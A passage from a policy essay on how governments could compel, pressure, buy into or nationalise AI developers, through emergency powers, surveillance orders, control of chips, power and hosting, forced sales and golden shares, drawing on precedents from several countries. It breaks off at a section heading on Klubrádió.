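Forced retraining is harder to justify because a retrained model looks like a new product. The government's best argument is that the Act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology. But the Supreme Court has been sceptical of claims to vast powers under vague statutes, and a developer could argue that the First Amendment protects training choices as editorial decisions. The closest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. One magistrate judge refused, another granted an order, and the FBI dropped the second case after someone else opened the phone. Those cases relied on a much vaguer law than the DPA. Compliance would also be harder to check than for a product like steel plate, because nobody can easily tell whether unwilling engineers have retrained a model well.

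Seizing a model's weights would give the government the most control, since it could then retrain the model itself. It could argue that weights are "materials", which the Defense Production Act defines broadly enough to include some technical information, and that it was only allocating them. But taking a company's property looks much more like the requisition power that Congress let lapse in 1953.

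A developer that received such an order would probably comply under protest and ask a judge to suspend it within days. Rozenshtein points out that a credible threat may be enough without an order. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that the administration's general approach to AI still relies on voluntary model reviews. But the Pentagon's Emil Michael has vowed to use executive powers against companies that don't cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*.

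Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it, which gives Congress a regular chance to narrow it. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of a stopgap funding package that became law in September, moved the expiry date to 11 December 2026. A House bill that cleared committee by 41 votes to 0 in April would allow priority orders only during a declared national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. This limit is weaker than it looks because the president declares national emergencies himself, and dozens are in force. The bill would restrain a president more by capping control of civilian distribution at one year, with a single extension of up to 180 days. A lapse would not cancel existing obligations, according to the law firm Haynes Boone.

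### Emergency economic powers and surveillance orders

To use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the president must first declare an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. He can then regulate or block dealings in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The law is better suited to banning transactions than to compelling a developer to provide a service. A president could try to use it to stop a developer from serving certain foreign customers, or to cut off a foreign developer such as Mistral from American cloud companies.

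The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) also lets the president "direct and compel" some dealings in property in which foreigners have an interest. Several American developers have Gulf investors, so a government lawyer might claim that their models count as partly foreign property. The claim looks weak, because shareholders don't normally own a company's assets. IEEPA also exempts information and informational materials, and federal judges relied on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. In early 2026, the Supreme Court struck down tariffs that Trump had imposed under IEEPA.

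Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close or take control of certain electronic devices in an emergency. Congress wrote it with radio stations in mind. Bullock and colleagues think the wording might cover computers and servers but consider such use unlikely.

Surveillance orders are the most routine of these powers. With a warrant, investigators can obtain a user's conversations with a chatbot, and a judge can forbid the company to tell the user. American intelligence agencies have used Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act to make communications companies help them monitor foreigners abroad. This monitoring also collects some Americans' messages.

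Two cases suggest how far a duty to assist can extend. In 2003 a federal appeals court refused to let the FBI eavesdrop through a car's built-in emergency assistance system, because doing so disabled the service the customer had paid for. A developer could cite this against an order to make its chatbot report on users. In 2013 the FBI demanded the encryption keys of Lavabit, a small email service, to monitor one customer, although the keys would have exposed every customer. The owner eventually handed them over and closed the company. An appeals court upheld the penalties against him, mainly because he had raised his objections too late.

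In each of these American cases, the company at least received an order that it could contest, but Russian operators usually receive no such order. Since the late 1990s, telecom companies and internet providers in Russia have had to install, at their own expense, equipment that connects their networks to the Federal Security Service. An officer needs a court's permission to listen but doesn't have to show it to the operator. The European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously in 2015 that this system invited abuse. At least one provider, in Volgograd, had refused to install the equipment and kept its licence after going to court, but few others followed its example.

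An equivalent for AI would be a permanent government connection to a developer's stored conversations. Officials might justify it as a way to catch terrorists, and it might catch some. But officials could then search the conversations without sending the developer an order it could refuse, and the developer could no longer tell whether they were looking for a terrorist or an opposition campaign's plans.

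### When governments ran the telephones

The US government took over the country's telephone and telegraph networks during the First World War. Congress authorised the takeover in July 1918, and Albert Burleson, the postmaster general, who had long wanted the Post Office to own the networks, took charge on 1 August. The companies' managers kept running them under his direction, and the government guaranteed payments to the owners.

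AT&T did fairly well under the takeover. Burleson raised long-distance rates and added connection charges, and in June 1919 the Supreme Court held that state regulators could not stop him. A company that dislikes its regulators may prefer a federal takeover to independence. Clarence Mackay, who ran the rival Postal Telegraph company, opposed Burleson, and Burleson put other managers in charge of the company. Burleson also took control of the undersea cables just after the armistice of November 1918, so critics suspected that he wanted to control news from the peace conference. Congress made the government return the networks at the end of July 1919, almost nine months after the armistice. Public anger over prices and service contributed to this decision, as did the original law, which limited the takeover to the war.

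In January 2007 President Hugo Chávez announced that Venezuela would nationalise CANTV, its largest telecom operator, which an earlier government had privatised in 1991. He called the company strategic, and many poor and rural Venezuelans lacked a telephone line. The American company Verizon, CANTV's largest shareholder, had agreed in 2006 to sell its stake of about 28.5 per cent to companies linked to the Mexican billionaire Carlos Slim for $677 million, but the government had not approved the sale. Verizon instead sold the stake to the state for $572 million. By May the government held about 86 per cent of CANTV.

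The government's purchase of CANTV was quick because the owners got most of what their shares were worth and had little hope of a better buyer. By 2019 the monitoring group NetBlocks was recording blocks on YouTube and other services on CANTV's network during speeches by the opposition leader, Juan Guaidó. State ownership can't fully explain the blocking, since Telefónica's Venezuelan subsidiary stayed private and also blocked websites on government orders. But owning CANTV gave the government direct control over the company's staff and customer data.

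### The steel seizure of 1952

In April 1952, during the Korean War, steelworkers were about to strike. President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills, arguing that soldiers would otherwise run short of weapons. The DPA still contained its requisition power, but the government called that procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". Truman instead relied on his general powers as president and commander in chief, without a law that allowed the seizure.

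The steel companies sued. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, decided on 2 June, the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three. Congress had considered giving presidents a power to seize plants in labour disputes in 1947 and had decided against it. Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion became the standard way to analyse presidential power. It distinguishes three situations:

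1. The president acts with the approval of Congress, express or implied. His power is then at its greatest, and courts will usually uphold the act.
2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. The outcome is uncertain and depends on circumstances.
3. The president acts against the will of Congress. His power is at its lowest, and he wins only if the Constitution gives the matter to him alone.

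A president might cite an imminent cyberattack by a foreign state and order officials to copy the weights of a developer's best unreleased model and run it on government computers. His lawyers would argue that Congress has approved this, because the Defense Production Act lets him allocate materials and services. The developer would argue that Congress deliberately let the power to requisition property lapse in 1953, so the order defies its will. A cautious judge might answer that legislators in 1953 had no view about AI and that the case falls between approval and prohibition. The president would probably lose if he relied on his general powers alone, as Truman did, but would have a real chance of winning if the judge accepted his reading of "allocate".

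Winning in court might not help a developer much if the government had already copied its model weights. Truman returned the mills on the day of the ruling, 55 days after seizing them, but a government could not hand back copied weights in the same way. The first court order against the seizure came after three weeks, while officials with access to the right computers could copy the weights in hours. The Constitution would still require the government to pay for what it took, but money would not restore the developer's control over how the copy was used.

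### Who can cut off chips, power and hosting

A government that controls what a developer needs doesn't have to take the model. Davutoğlu, in *How AI is becoming a core instrument of state power*, argues that Washington already shapes the industry this way, through chips and computing power instead of ownership. The inputs differ a good deal in how quickly someone could withdraw them:

| Input | Who could cut it off or redirect it | How fast | Least exposed |
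|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | The Commerce Department, the chip companies | Weeks for new deliveries, longer before a shortage hurts | Google, which designs its own |
| Electricity | Utilities, grid operators, the energy secretary in an emergency | Minutes to hours | Sites with their own generators |
| Permits | Counties, states, federal agencies | Months or years | Companies with many sites |
| Cloud hosting | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle and smaller firms | A day or two | Developers that own their data centres |

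Chips already in a data centre keep working, so a developer would feel a cut in supply gradually, but a long cut could be decisive. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests that the government could use the DPA to claim so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model, but acknowledges that lawyers dispute this. In the earlier example, the government would place a priority order for all 1,000 processors. The reason could be a government project to build advanced AI. An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June proposed studying the idea of such a project.

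Cutting off electricity is the fastest physical way to shut down a data centre. During a winter storm in January 2026, the Energy Department used emergency orders to let grid operators call on data centres' backup generators. A 2025 Texas law lets the state's grid operator cut power to large new users when supplies run short. Both measures treat data centres alike and protect households from blackouts. Using them against one developer would be conspicuous, and a grid operator would need a technical excuse.

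Permits are more useful for rewarding companies than for punishing them, because companies want new sites quickly. In Memphis, xAI ran gas turbines for its data centre for about a year before the county health department gave it an air permit for 15 of them in July 2025. Officials could overlook such a delay for one company and enforce the rule strictly against another. The federal government has also offered its own land for data centres and chooses which developers may build there.

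Political pressure can disrupt cloud hosting with less legal effort than any other input AI developers need. In December 2010 Amazon stopped hosting WikiLeaks within a day of a call from the staff of Senator Joe Lieberman, who chaired the Senate's homeland security committee. Amazon said WikiLeaks had broken its terms and denied that the call was the reason. In January 2021, after the attack on the Capitol, Amazon gave Parler, a social network popular with Trump's supporters, little more than a day's notice before it stopped hosting the site, and Parler stayed offline for about a month. A frontier model needs far more hardware than a website, so moving it to a new host would take longer.

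Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings with Anthropic raised this danger, because the company rents much of its computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of them military contractors. The formal designation that followed was narrower. Amodei (2026) said in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that it covered only the use of Claude in work on military contracts. All three cloud companies kept offering Claude to their other customers. Amazon and Google had billions of dollars at stake as investors in Anthropic, unlike a host that owns no shares in the developer.

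## Dependent owners, forced sales and state shareholdings

Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic, which gave them a reason to keep hosting Claude when Hegseth attacked the company. But owners with other businesses may also restrain a newspaper or an AI developer to protect those businesses from the government. If they refuse, officials can make ownership so costly that they sell to an ally of the ruling party. The government can also become a shareholder.

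### Owners who need the state elsewhere

Most of Turkey's large media owners made their money in construction, energy, banking or tourism, where they needed state contracts and permits. In mid-May 2013 the Doğuş group won the right to redevelop an Istanbul cruise port with a $702 million bid. Two weeks later, police cleared protesters from Istanbul's Gezi Park and demonstrations spread across the country. Doğuş's news channel, NTV (unrelated to the Russian one), barely covered them at first. CNN Türk, which then belonged to Doğan, showed a documentary about penguins. A crowd gathered outside NTV's offices, and the head of Doğuş's media division apologised to his staff and soon resigned.

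Doğuş's port deal still needed the government's final approval, and everyone in the newsroom could work out that an offended prime minister might block it. But nobody has shown that a minister told Doğuş what to broadcast, and its editors may simply have misjudged the story.

Turkey's deposit insurance fund, the TMSF, gave the government a way to choose new owners for media companies. When about twenty banks failed around 2001, the fund compensated depositors and took over the bankers' other assets to recover the money, as such funds should. Several of the bankers owned newspapers and television channels. In April 2007 the TMSF seized the daily *Sabah* and the channel ATV, saying that their former owner, whose bank had failed, had kept a hidden interest in them. In December it sold both to Çalık Holding, the only bidder, for $1.1 billion. Çalık's chief executive was Erdoğan's son-in-law,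 and two state banks lent the company $750 million of the price.

The fund repeated the process in May 2013, seizing the newspaper *Akşam* and other outlets over their owner's debts. It appointed a former MP from Erdoğan's party as *Akşam*'s editor and within months sold the paper to an open admirer of Erdoğan. The debts were real in both cases, so a court would have struggled to fault the seizures. Friends of the government benefited from the later sales, because officials ran them and state banks decided who could afford to bid.

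A foreign parent company does not necessarily protect an outlet. Magyar Telekom, a subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom, owned Origo, one of Hungary's leading news sites. In 2014 Origo investigated the hotel bills that János Lázár, Viktor Orbán's chief of staff, had run up on official trips abroad. In June its editor-in-chief, Gergő Sáling, lost his job, and much of the newsroom resigned. Magyar Telekom said it was reorganising the site and denied any political pressure. *Gasping for Air* (Mong, Nagy and colleagues, 2015) reports that many observers concluded smaller media owners stood no chance if a company backed by Deutsche Telekom gave way.

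Deutsche Telekom's size may have made Origo more vulnerable to government pressure. The site earned a tiny fraction of Magyar Telekom's revenue. The company's mobile business depended on radio frequencies allocated by the state, and the government had extended its rights to them in 2013. A small publisher that didn't need those frequencies would have had less to lose. Magyar Telekom sold Origo a year and a half later to a company with ties to relatives of the central bank governor, and the site became one of the most vocal pro-government outlets.

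Several leading AI models have owners or backers in a similar position:

| Owner or backer | Power over a frontier model | Where it needs the US government |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Full control of Gemini, minority stake in Anthropic | Remedies in two monopoly cases, cloud contracts |
| Microsoft | Large minority stake in OpenAI, supplies some of its computing power | Software and cloud contracts |
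| Amazon | Minority stake in Anthropic, supplies much of its computing power | A Federal Trade Commission monopoly case, cloud contracts, satellite licences |
| Meta | Full control of its Muse models | Rules on privacy, children and advertising |
| SpaceX | Full control of Grok | Rocket contracts, launch and satellite licences |

A measure that cut Alphabet's yearly revenue by 1 per cent would cost it more than $4 billion. Gemini's answers about any one minister earn the company almost nothing, so its managers would need a strong commitment to honest answers to risk such a loss.

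In 2025, Meta, X and YouTube paid about $25 million, $10 million and $24.5 million to settle lawsuits Trump had brought over the suspension of his accounts after the attack on the Capitol. Many lawyers thought the suits were weak, since the constitutional right to free speech binds the government, not private companies. The sums were small for firms of this size, and settling may have been cheaper than years in court. None of the settlements is known to have affected an AI model. Still, they were concessions of a kind, because all three firms paid a sitting president whose officials had decisions pending about their businesses.

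The government can also depend on the owner. Musk and Trump fell out in June 2025 over a budget bill, and Trump suggested cancelling Musk's government contracts. Musk threatened to retire the spacecraft that carries NASA's astronauts, then withdrew the threat within hours. Officials reviewed SpaceX's contracts and reportedly found most of them too important to cancel. This resembles the bargaining that Khomyanin and Prüfer modelled. The government's dependence on SpaceX protected Musk better than a court order would have, but it would not protect the public if he and Trump agreed.

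OpenAI and Anthropic sell little except AI, so a government can threaten fewer of their other interests. Their backers are more exposed to this pressure. Amazon cannot order Anthropic to retrain Claude, but it can decline to invest again or to reserve more chips for the company. An official who wanted Claude changed could raise it with Amazon, which has far more at stake in Washington. Amazon could then pass the request to Anthropic as a commercial concern, and Anthropic would have no government order to contest.

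### How a company ends up with a friendly buyer

Four days after Vladimir Putin's inauguration in May 2000, armed tax police raided the offices of Media-Most, the company through which Vladimir Gusinsky owned NTV. In June prosecutors jailed him for three days on a fraud charge. In July he agreed to sell Media-Most to the gas company Gazprom for $300 million and the cancellation of $473 million of debt. The press minister signed an annex to the contract promising that the prosecution would end. Gusinsky left Russia and refused to honour the deal, and in 2004 the European Court of Human Rights held that the state had used his detention to force a sale.

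Gazprom still took control of NTV. It had guaranteed Media-Most's loans, and a company under criminal investigation could hardly find other lenders. In April 2001 Gazprom used its position as creditor and shareholder to replace NTV's board and managers, and its guards took over the building. NTV's coverage changed over about three years. Its reporting on the Moscow theatre siege of October 2002 angered Putin, and the American manager Gazprom had installed lost his job. The last prominent independent political programmes ended in 2004. Gazprom had always called the takeover a business dispute, and for some months viewers could reasonably have believed it.

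The social network VKontakte changed owners without an obvious fall in value. In December 2011 its founder, Pavel Durov, publicly refused a demand from the security service to close opposition groups. In April 2013 police investigated him over a traffic incident and searched the company's offices. The same month his two co-founders sold their 48 per cent stake to an investment fund whose head sat on the board of the state oil company Rosneft. Durov said that the security service demanded data on the organisers of Ukraine's protest groups in December 2013 and that he refused. He sold his own 12 per cent in January 2014, and the company dismissed him as chief executive in April. By September Mail.ru, an internet group controlled by the billionaire Alisher Usmanov, owned the whole company.

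Russian prosecutors later built many criminal cases on VKontakte posts and on user data from the company. In 2021 firms linked to Gazprom took control of the company, and the son of Putin's deputy chief of staff became chief executive. Durov had run the network and been its public face, but he owned only 12 per cent of the shares, so the pressure on him mattered less than his partners' willingness to sell.

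KESMA, the foundation that brought together nearly 500 pro-government outlets in Hungary, was created at the end of a longer process. The state had moved its advertising to friendly media, foreign publishers had left, and by the summer of 2017 businessmen close to Orbán owned all the county daily newspapers. On the eve of the April 2018 election, those papers all ran the same interview with him. In November, pro-government owners donated their outlets, including Origo, to the new foundation. Owners seldom give away a business they regard as their own, so the donations suggest that several of them had been holding the outlets for Orbán's party. In 2020 the Constitutional Court upheld the decree that had exempted the merger from competition review.

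The sale of TikTok's American business had a much better justification. Members of both parties feared that the Chinese government could use TikTok's owner, ByteDance, to collect data on Americans or to influence what they saw. In April 2024 Congress passed a law giving ByteDance until 19 January 2025 to sell, and the Supreme Court upheld it unanimously. Trump then told the Justice Department not to enforce the law and repeatedly extended the deadline over the next year.

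Delaying enforcement of the TikTok law gave Trump more power over the companies involved than enforcing it would have. The penalty for hosting or distributing the app was up to $5,000 per user, or up to $850 billion for 170 million users. Apple, Google and Oracle kept serving TikTok, relying on letters from the attorney general that promised not to prosecute. Trump also had great influence over who could buy the business and when.

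The new joint venture took over in January 2026. Oracle, whose founder Larry Ellison is an ally of Trump, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX each got 15 per cent. ByteDance kept just under 20 per cent. Vice President JD Vance had valued the business at about $14 billion, while some analysts had estimated $40 billion or more. The venture controls content moderation and retrains the recommendation algorithm on American data.

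Within days, users complained that videos critical of immigration officers would not upload. The company blamed a power failure at a data centre. The complaints prove little by themselves, because other videos failed to upload too. The purchase did remove one government's possible influence over the app, but it also put in charge investors whom Trump had approved. He had joked that he would have made the venture entirely "MAGA" if he could.

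Price is the main obstacle to repeating this kind of sale with a leading AI developer. *Sabah* and ATV cost $1.1 billion. In June 2026 private investors valued OpenAI at $850 billion and Anthropic at more than $900 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes* (2026). A government would have to damage either company enormously before an ally could afford it, and many of the researchers would probably leave in the meantime.

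Someone close to a government may still try to buy a developer. In February 2025 Musk, who was then running the Trump administration's cost-cutting effort, led a group that offered $97.4 billion for control of OpenAI. Its board refused, and no official is known to have pressed it to accept. A government could also use antitrust law. In November 2024 the Biden Justice Department asked a court to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic, but the department dropped the request under Trump in March 2025. If a later administration won such an order, it could influence which buyers regulators approved.

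The Turkish example would apply most closely if a developer collapsed financially. Fortune (2026) reported that the leading developers were burning tens of billions of dollars a year in mid-2026, except for Anthropic, whose profits it called fragile. A developer that ran out of money would be worth far less and would need a rescuer quickly. An American bankruptcy judge, unlike the Turkish fund, must answer to creditors who want the highest price. But the government could still offer emergency loans to one bidder and threaten another with a merger review.

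### Which shareholder rights matter

Governments can also get influence without finding a buyer. A shareholding bundles several rights, and a government may hold a few of them without the others:

| Right | What the holder can do | Government that has it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the profits | Collect dividends and sell at a gain | The United States in Intel |
| Votes | Help to elect directors and decide on mergers | The United States in Intel, mostly bound to follow the board |
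| Board seat | See confidential plans and vote on them | China in ByteDance's main Chinese unit, the United States in US Steel |
| Veto | Block named decisions | The United States in US Steel |
| Say over key staff | Decide who controls content | China in ByteDance's main Chinese unit |

A board seat usually comes with access to information, which can be more useful than the vote. A director at an AI developer might learn months early that a new model can break into computer networks, or that the company plans to refuse a government contract.

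The Chinese state uses shareholdings as small as 1 per cent to gain some control over companies. Chinese officials call these holdings "special management shares", and foreigners call them golden shares. Sayari (2026), which sells ownership data, traces the idea to a plan to let media companies grow with private money while the state kept some influence. According to company documents described in the Irish Times' *China moves to take golden shares in Alibaba and Tencent units* (2023), three state groups paid 2 million yuan, less than €300,000, for 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese unit in April 2021. That price valued the whole unit at 200 million yuan, a negligible sum for the business behind China's most popular video app.

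The state groups got one of three board seats and gave it to Wu Shugang, a former internet regulator. The other two directors could outvote him on ordinary business, but the company needed his approval to appoint or dismiss the editor-in-chief, who decides what its Chinese platforms censor. He could also chair the content safety committee or choose its chair. The equivalent at an AI developer would be a government director who had to approve whoever controls the model's system instructions.

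Companies have tried to pick a more lenient official shareholder. Tencent pushed for an agency from its home city of Shenzhen instead of the national internet regulator's fund, and Bilibili's managers wanted one from Shanghai. Giving the state a golden share does not protect a company from the regulator. The law professor Angela Huyue Zhang notes in Oman Observer's *China's golden tech grab* (2022) that the regulator fined the social network Weibo 44 times in 11 months, although a body it backed had a seat on Weibo's board. Zhang also thinks that such a director has little effect on daily operations. That may be true of prices or working conditions, but it is not true where the company's own rules let the director choose the censor.

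State money is now reaching China's AI developers too. *DeepSeek and China's AI boom are increasingly powered by state money* (Lazarus, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's first outside investment came from the government. WireScreen (2026), another data company, traced a combined 18.1 per cent of the Beijing company behind the developer Moonshot to 18 government bodies. None of them is listed as a direct shareholder, because they invest through layers of funds. Such holdings may carry no special rights. China's rulers can give orders without owning shares, but an elected government with weaker powers could copy the method.

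### Washington becomes a shareholder

The United States obtained its first golden share in June 2025, when Trump let Japan's Nippon Steel buy US Steel. Under it, the government can appoint one independent director and block plant closures, a move of the headquarters, and the transfer of jobs abroad. In September it used the veto to stop the company from closing an Illinois steelworks with 800 employees. The government was able to demand the share because it can review foreign takeovers for security risks. Abu Dhabi's MGX and other foreign investors have put money into American AI developers, so officials might try to extract similar terms from one of those developers.

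A Harvard Law Review case note, *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*, gives the best defence of the arrangement. It argues that the company must consent, that courts would probably uphold the terms, and that a veto is more flexible than a fixed rule because managers can argue their case each time. The note accepts that a condition that violated a company's constitutional rights could be challenged, and a veto over what a chatbot says about politics might be such a condition. But managers who must keep persuading the same officials also have a reason not to annoy them on other subjects.

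PublicSource found in company filings that Trump, or someone he chooses, holds the share's powers while he is president. Under any other president, they pass to the Treasury and Commerce departments. Presidents often delegate decisions, but a company's rules seldom give a power to a named politician.

Intel is the nearest precedent for AI developers. In August 2025 Trump called on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his business links with China. Tan went to the White House, and two weeks after Trump's demand the government agreed to take a 9.9 per cent stake in the company. It paid about $8.9 billion for the shares, using money it had already awarded to Intel as subsidies for chip factories.

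The government's argument for taking a stake in Intel was reasonable. Taxpayers were already funding the company, which was the main American firm able to make advanced chips, and a share of any recovery was better than giving the money away. Bloomberg Government's *US Government Stake in Intel Has Jumped 300% to $36 Billion* (2026) reported that the stake was worth about $36 billion by April 2026.

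Intel described the investment as passive, with no board seat and no special access to information. OPB's *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company* (2025) reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, promised not to meddle. But the contract in Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) gives the government more influence than "passive" suggests, in three ways.

1. The government must normally vote for whatever Intel's board recommends. If every share votes and 55 per cent of the other shareholders oppose the board, it still wins by about 50.4 to 49.6 per cent, thanks to the government's 9.9 per cent. Directors may come to value a shareholder who can save their jobs.
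2. The government may vote as it likes on any proposal that would seriously harm Intel's relationship with the government. At an AI developer, a shareholder proposal to forbid work on surveillance might qualify.
3. If Intel gives up majority ownership of its chip factories, the government may buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each. At the price in April 2026, about $83, that option would have been worth roughly $15 billion, mostly at the other shareholders' expense. It discourages a sale about as strongly as a veto would.

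The contract cannot stop other companies from guessing what the president wants, and analysts wondered whether firms would order Intel's chips to please him, according to OPB. An Intel investor sued Tan and Lutnick in March 2026, alleging that the company's leaders had breached their duties by agreeing to the deal (Bloomberg Government's *Howard Lutnick, Intel CEO Sued Over Firm's Sale of 10% to US* (2026)).

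### What a 5 per cent stake in OpenAI would change

The idea of extending this to AI came partly from the industry. Altman had discussed it with the administration for more than a year before it became public in June 2026. OpenAI would give the government shares to seed a fund that would pay dividends to all Americans, much as Alaska shares its oil money (Deutscher (2026), *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*). In July the Financial Times reported that Altman had floated 5 per cent. He reportedly suggested that all the leading AI companies do the same (Moon (2026), *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). A source told Reuters that Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake (PYMNTS (2026), *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm*), although Anthropic had proposed national funds with stakes in AI.

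Trump told TIME in an interview published on 1 October that he would not nationalise the developers. Asked why the government did not take shares in them as it had in Intel, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). In May he told Fortune that he "should have asked for more" of Intel (Malay Mail, 2026).

At OpenAI's June valuation, a 5 per cent stake would be worth $42.5 billion. If the shares came on Intel's terms, the government would benefit financially but gain very little formal power. It could not appoint a director, and OpenAI's board answers to the nonprofit foundation that chooses it. It would have no right to see unreleased models, read users' conversations, copy the weights or change ChatGPT's instructions. A party that wanted any of these things would do better to use the licences, contracts and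 emergency powers it already has.

Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) notes that a government stake in AI companies would give Washington a financial reason to help them grow. If the Commerce Department found a dangerous flaw in OpenAI's best model and took it offline, as it did with Anthropic's, and OpenAI's value fell by a tenth, the public fund holding the stake would lose $4.25 billion. An honest regulator might ignore that loss, but the president's critics would have a new reason to doubt every lenient decision.

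The danger is greater if only some companies hand over shares. If the government owned 5 per cent of OpenAI and none of Anthropic, it would profit whenever a customer switched from Claude to ChatGPT, including a customer who switched because of a supply chain risk designation. Altman's proposal that every leading company give the same percentage would remove most of the incentive to favour one of them over another. But developers too small to join the scheme would be competing against firms that the state partly owns.

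The media scholar Ethan Zuckerman suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (2026) that companies may want the state as a shareholder to insure themselves against regulation, Chinese competition and their own losses. But a company that offers shares to avoid trouble also shows officials that it can be persuaded to make concessions, and their next request might concern its AI model.

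### The case for public ownership

The American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in June 2026, would put a one-time 50 per cent tax, payable in shares, on companies with at least $200 million in yearly AI sales. A public fund would hold the shares and pay out 5 per cent of its value each year. Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion, so the first payment would be about $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for every American. The bill is unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026).

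*The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, by Sanders, makes two arguments. The first is that developers trained their models on humanity's books, code, art and conversations, mostly without asking or paying, so the public deserves a return. The second is that a few billionaires now make decisions that will affect everybody, and voters can remove a government but not Zuckerberg or Musk. Someone who worries about Musk's control of Grok cannot dismiss this second argument by saying that politicians are untrustworthy, because the present owners answer to even fewer people.

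Sanders therefore wants the shares to carry votes, along with equal representation on each company's board. According to the bill's summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a seven-member commission would hold the votes. The president would nominate its members from a list supplied by Congress, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to the same party.

Those safeguards look weaker after the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, which came eleven days after Sanders introduced the bill. A president could probably dismiss commissioners who used executive power, and voting half the shares of an industry might well count as using it. Even without dismissals, four commissioners from one party could decide how the public's shares are voted at every large American developer, so a ruling party would no longer have to pressure five companies separately.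 That would undo the main protection in Besley and Prat's model, where buying silence costs more as the number of independent firms rises.

The size of the government's holding is also uncertain. American Action Forum, a think tank critical of the bill, points out that companies would have to pay with newly issued shares. If a company with 100 shares issues 50 more, the government owns a third of it; the company would have to issue 100 for the government to own half. Whether the government holds a third or half could determine whether the commission controls a company or needs allies among the other shareholders.

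One part of the bill would make capture harder by requiring companies such as Alphabet and SpaceX to separate their AI businesses from their other businesses within 90 days. Gemini's managers would then no longer have to worry about a monopoly case over search, and Grok would no longer share an owner with a rocket contractor.

Sanders cites Norway's oil fund, which shows that a state can own a great deal without controlling much. The fund cannot hold more than 10 per cent of the voting shares in any company, and it invests only outside Norway, so no Norwegian government can use it to reward or punish a Norwegian firm. An American AI fund would hold large stakes in domestic companies, which Norway's rules prevent. Shares without votes would pay the same dividends and give the commission much less power, but the public could not use them to block harmful decisions, which is Sanders's second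 aim.

### One national project

Full nationalisation would go further by merging the leading developers into a single project under government control. Alex Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, warned other executives in June that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize", Fortune reports. The strongest arguments for nationalisation concern safety. Competing companies have reasons to cut corners, and each additional company with a dangerous model is another target for thieves. A single project could slow down when tests went badly, guard one set of weights as closely as nuclear secrets, and keep models that help to design weapons off the market.

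*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) weighs these arguments for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of misuse by criminals and terrorists as low under an American national project and high if companies carry on much as they do now. They rate the risk that bad rulers or values become permanent as high under a national project and medium under the present system. These ratings are judgements, not measurements, and they consider both paths unacceptably dangerous. By their ratings, merging the companies would reduce one risk of misuse but increase another.

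Those who oppose a national project reply that its founders cannot choose their successors. If each presidential election has a 10 per cent chance of producing a government willing to use the project against its opponents, the chance of at least one such government over five elections is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. That government would inherit the models, the computers, the staff and the legal authority, and could start by replacing the director, without having to threaten investors, find a friendly buyer or test the limits of the Defense Production Act.

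Secrecy would make partisan control of a developer harder to notice. An Anthropic employee who objects to a change in Claude can resign, join a competitor and describe much of what happened. In a classified project, there might be no competitor to join, and describing the change could be a crime. Outside auditors would need the government's permission to test the model for loyalty to the government.

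Supporters of a government AI project can answer that private ownership doesn't guarantee protection from partisan control either, since governments already have many ways to pressure companies. They can also argue that a law could give the project an independent board, auditors from both parties and a fixed end date. The end date worked for the telephone networks, which Congress made the government return in 1919, and the government kept nothing that would have let it run a second network. But a government that returned an AI project to its former owners could keep a copy of every model.

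## How far courts have protected companies

A company that thinks a government is abusing its powers can sue, but winning helps only if the ruling comes while the company still has customers, and if officials obey it. The wait has varied enormously. The times in this table run from the government's action:

| Company | Government's action | First helpful court order | Main ruling | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
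| Perkins Coie, US law firm | Executive order, March 2025 | 6 days | 8 weeks | Whole order blocked, appeal pending |
| Anthropic, California case | Blacklisting, February 2026 | 4 weeks | 6 months | Most measures blocked, one exclusion still in force |
| MediaOne, Indian news channel | Refusal to renew its permission, January 2022 | 6 weeks | 14 months | Back on air |
| Klubrádió, Hungarian radio station | Loss of its frequency, February 2021 | None | 5 years | A chance to sue again |
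| RCTV, Venezuelan television channel | Refusal to renew its licence, May 2007 | None | 8 years | An order that Venezuela ignored |

In the three faster cases, judges suspended the government's action first and decided later whether it was lawful. To get such an order, a company usually has to show that it is likely to win and that waiting for a final ruling would cause harm that money couldn't repair.

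### Klubrádió's five years off the air

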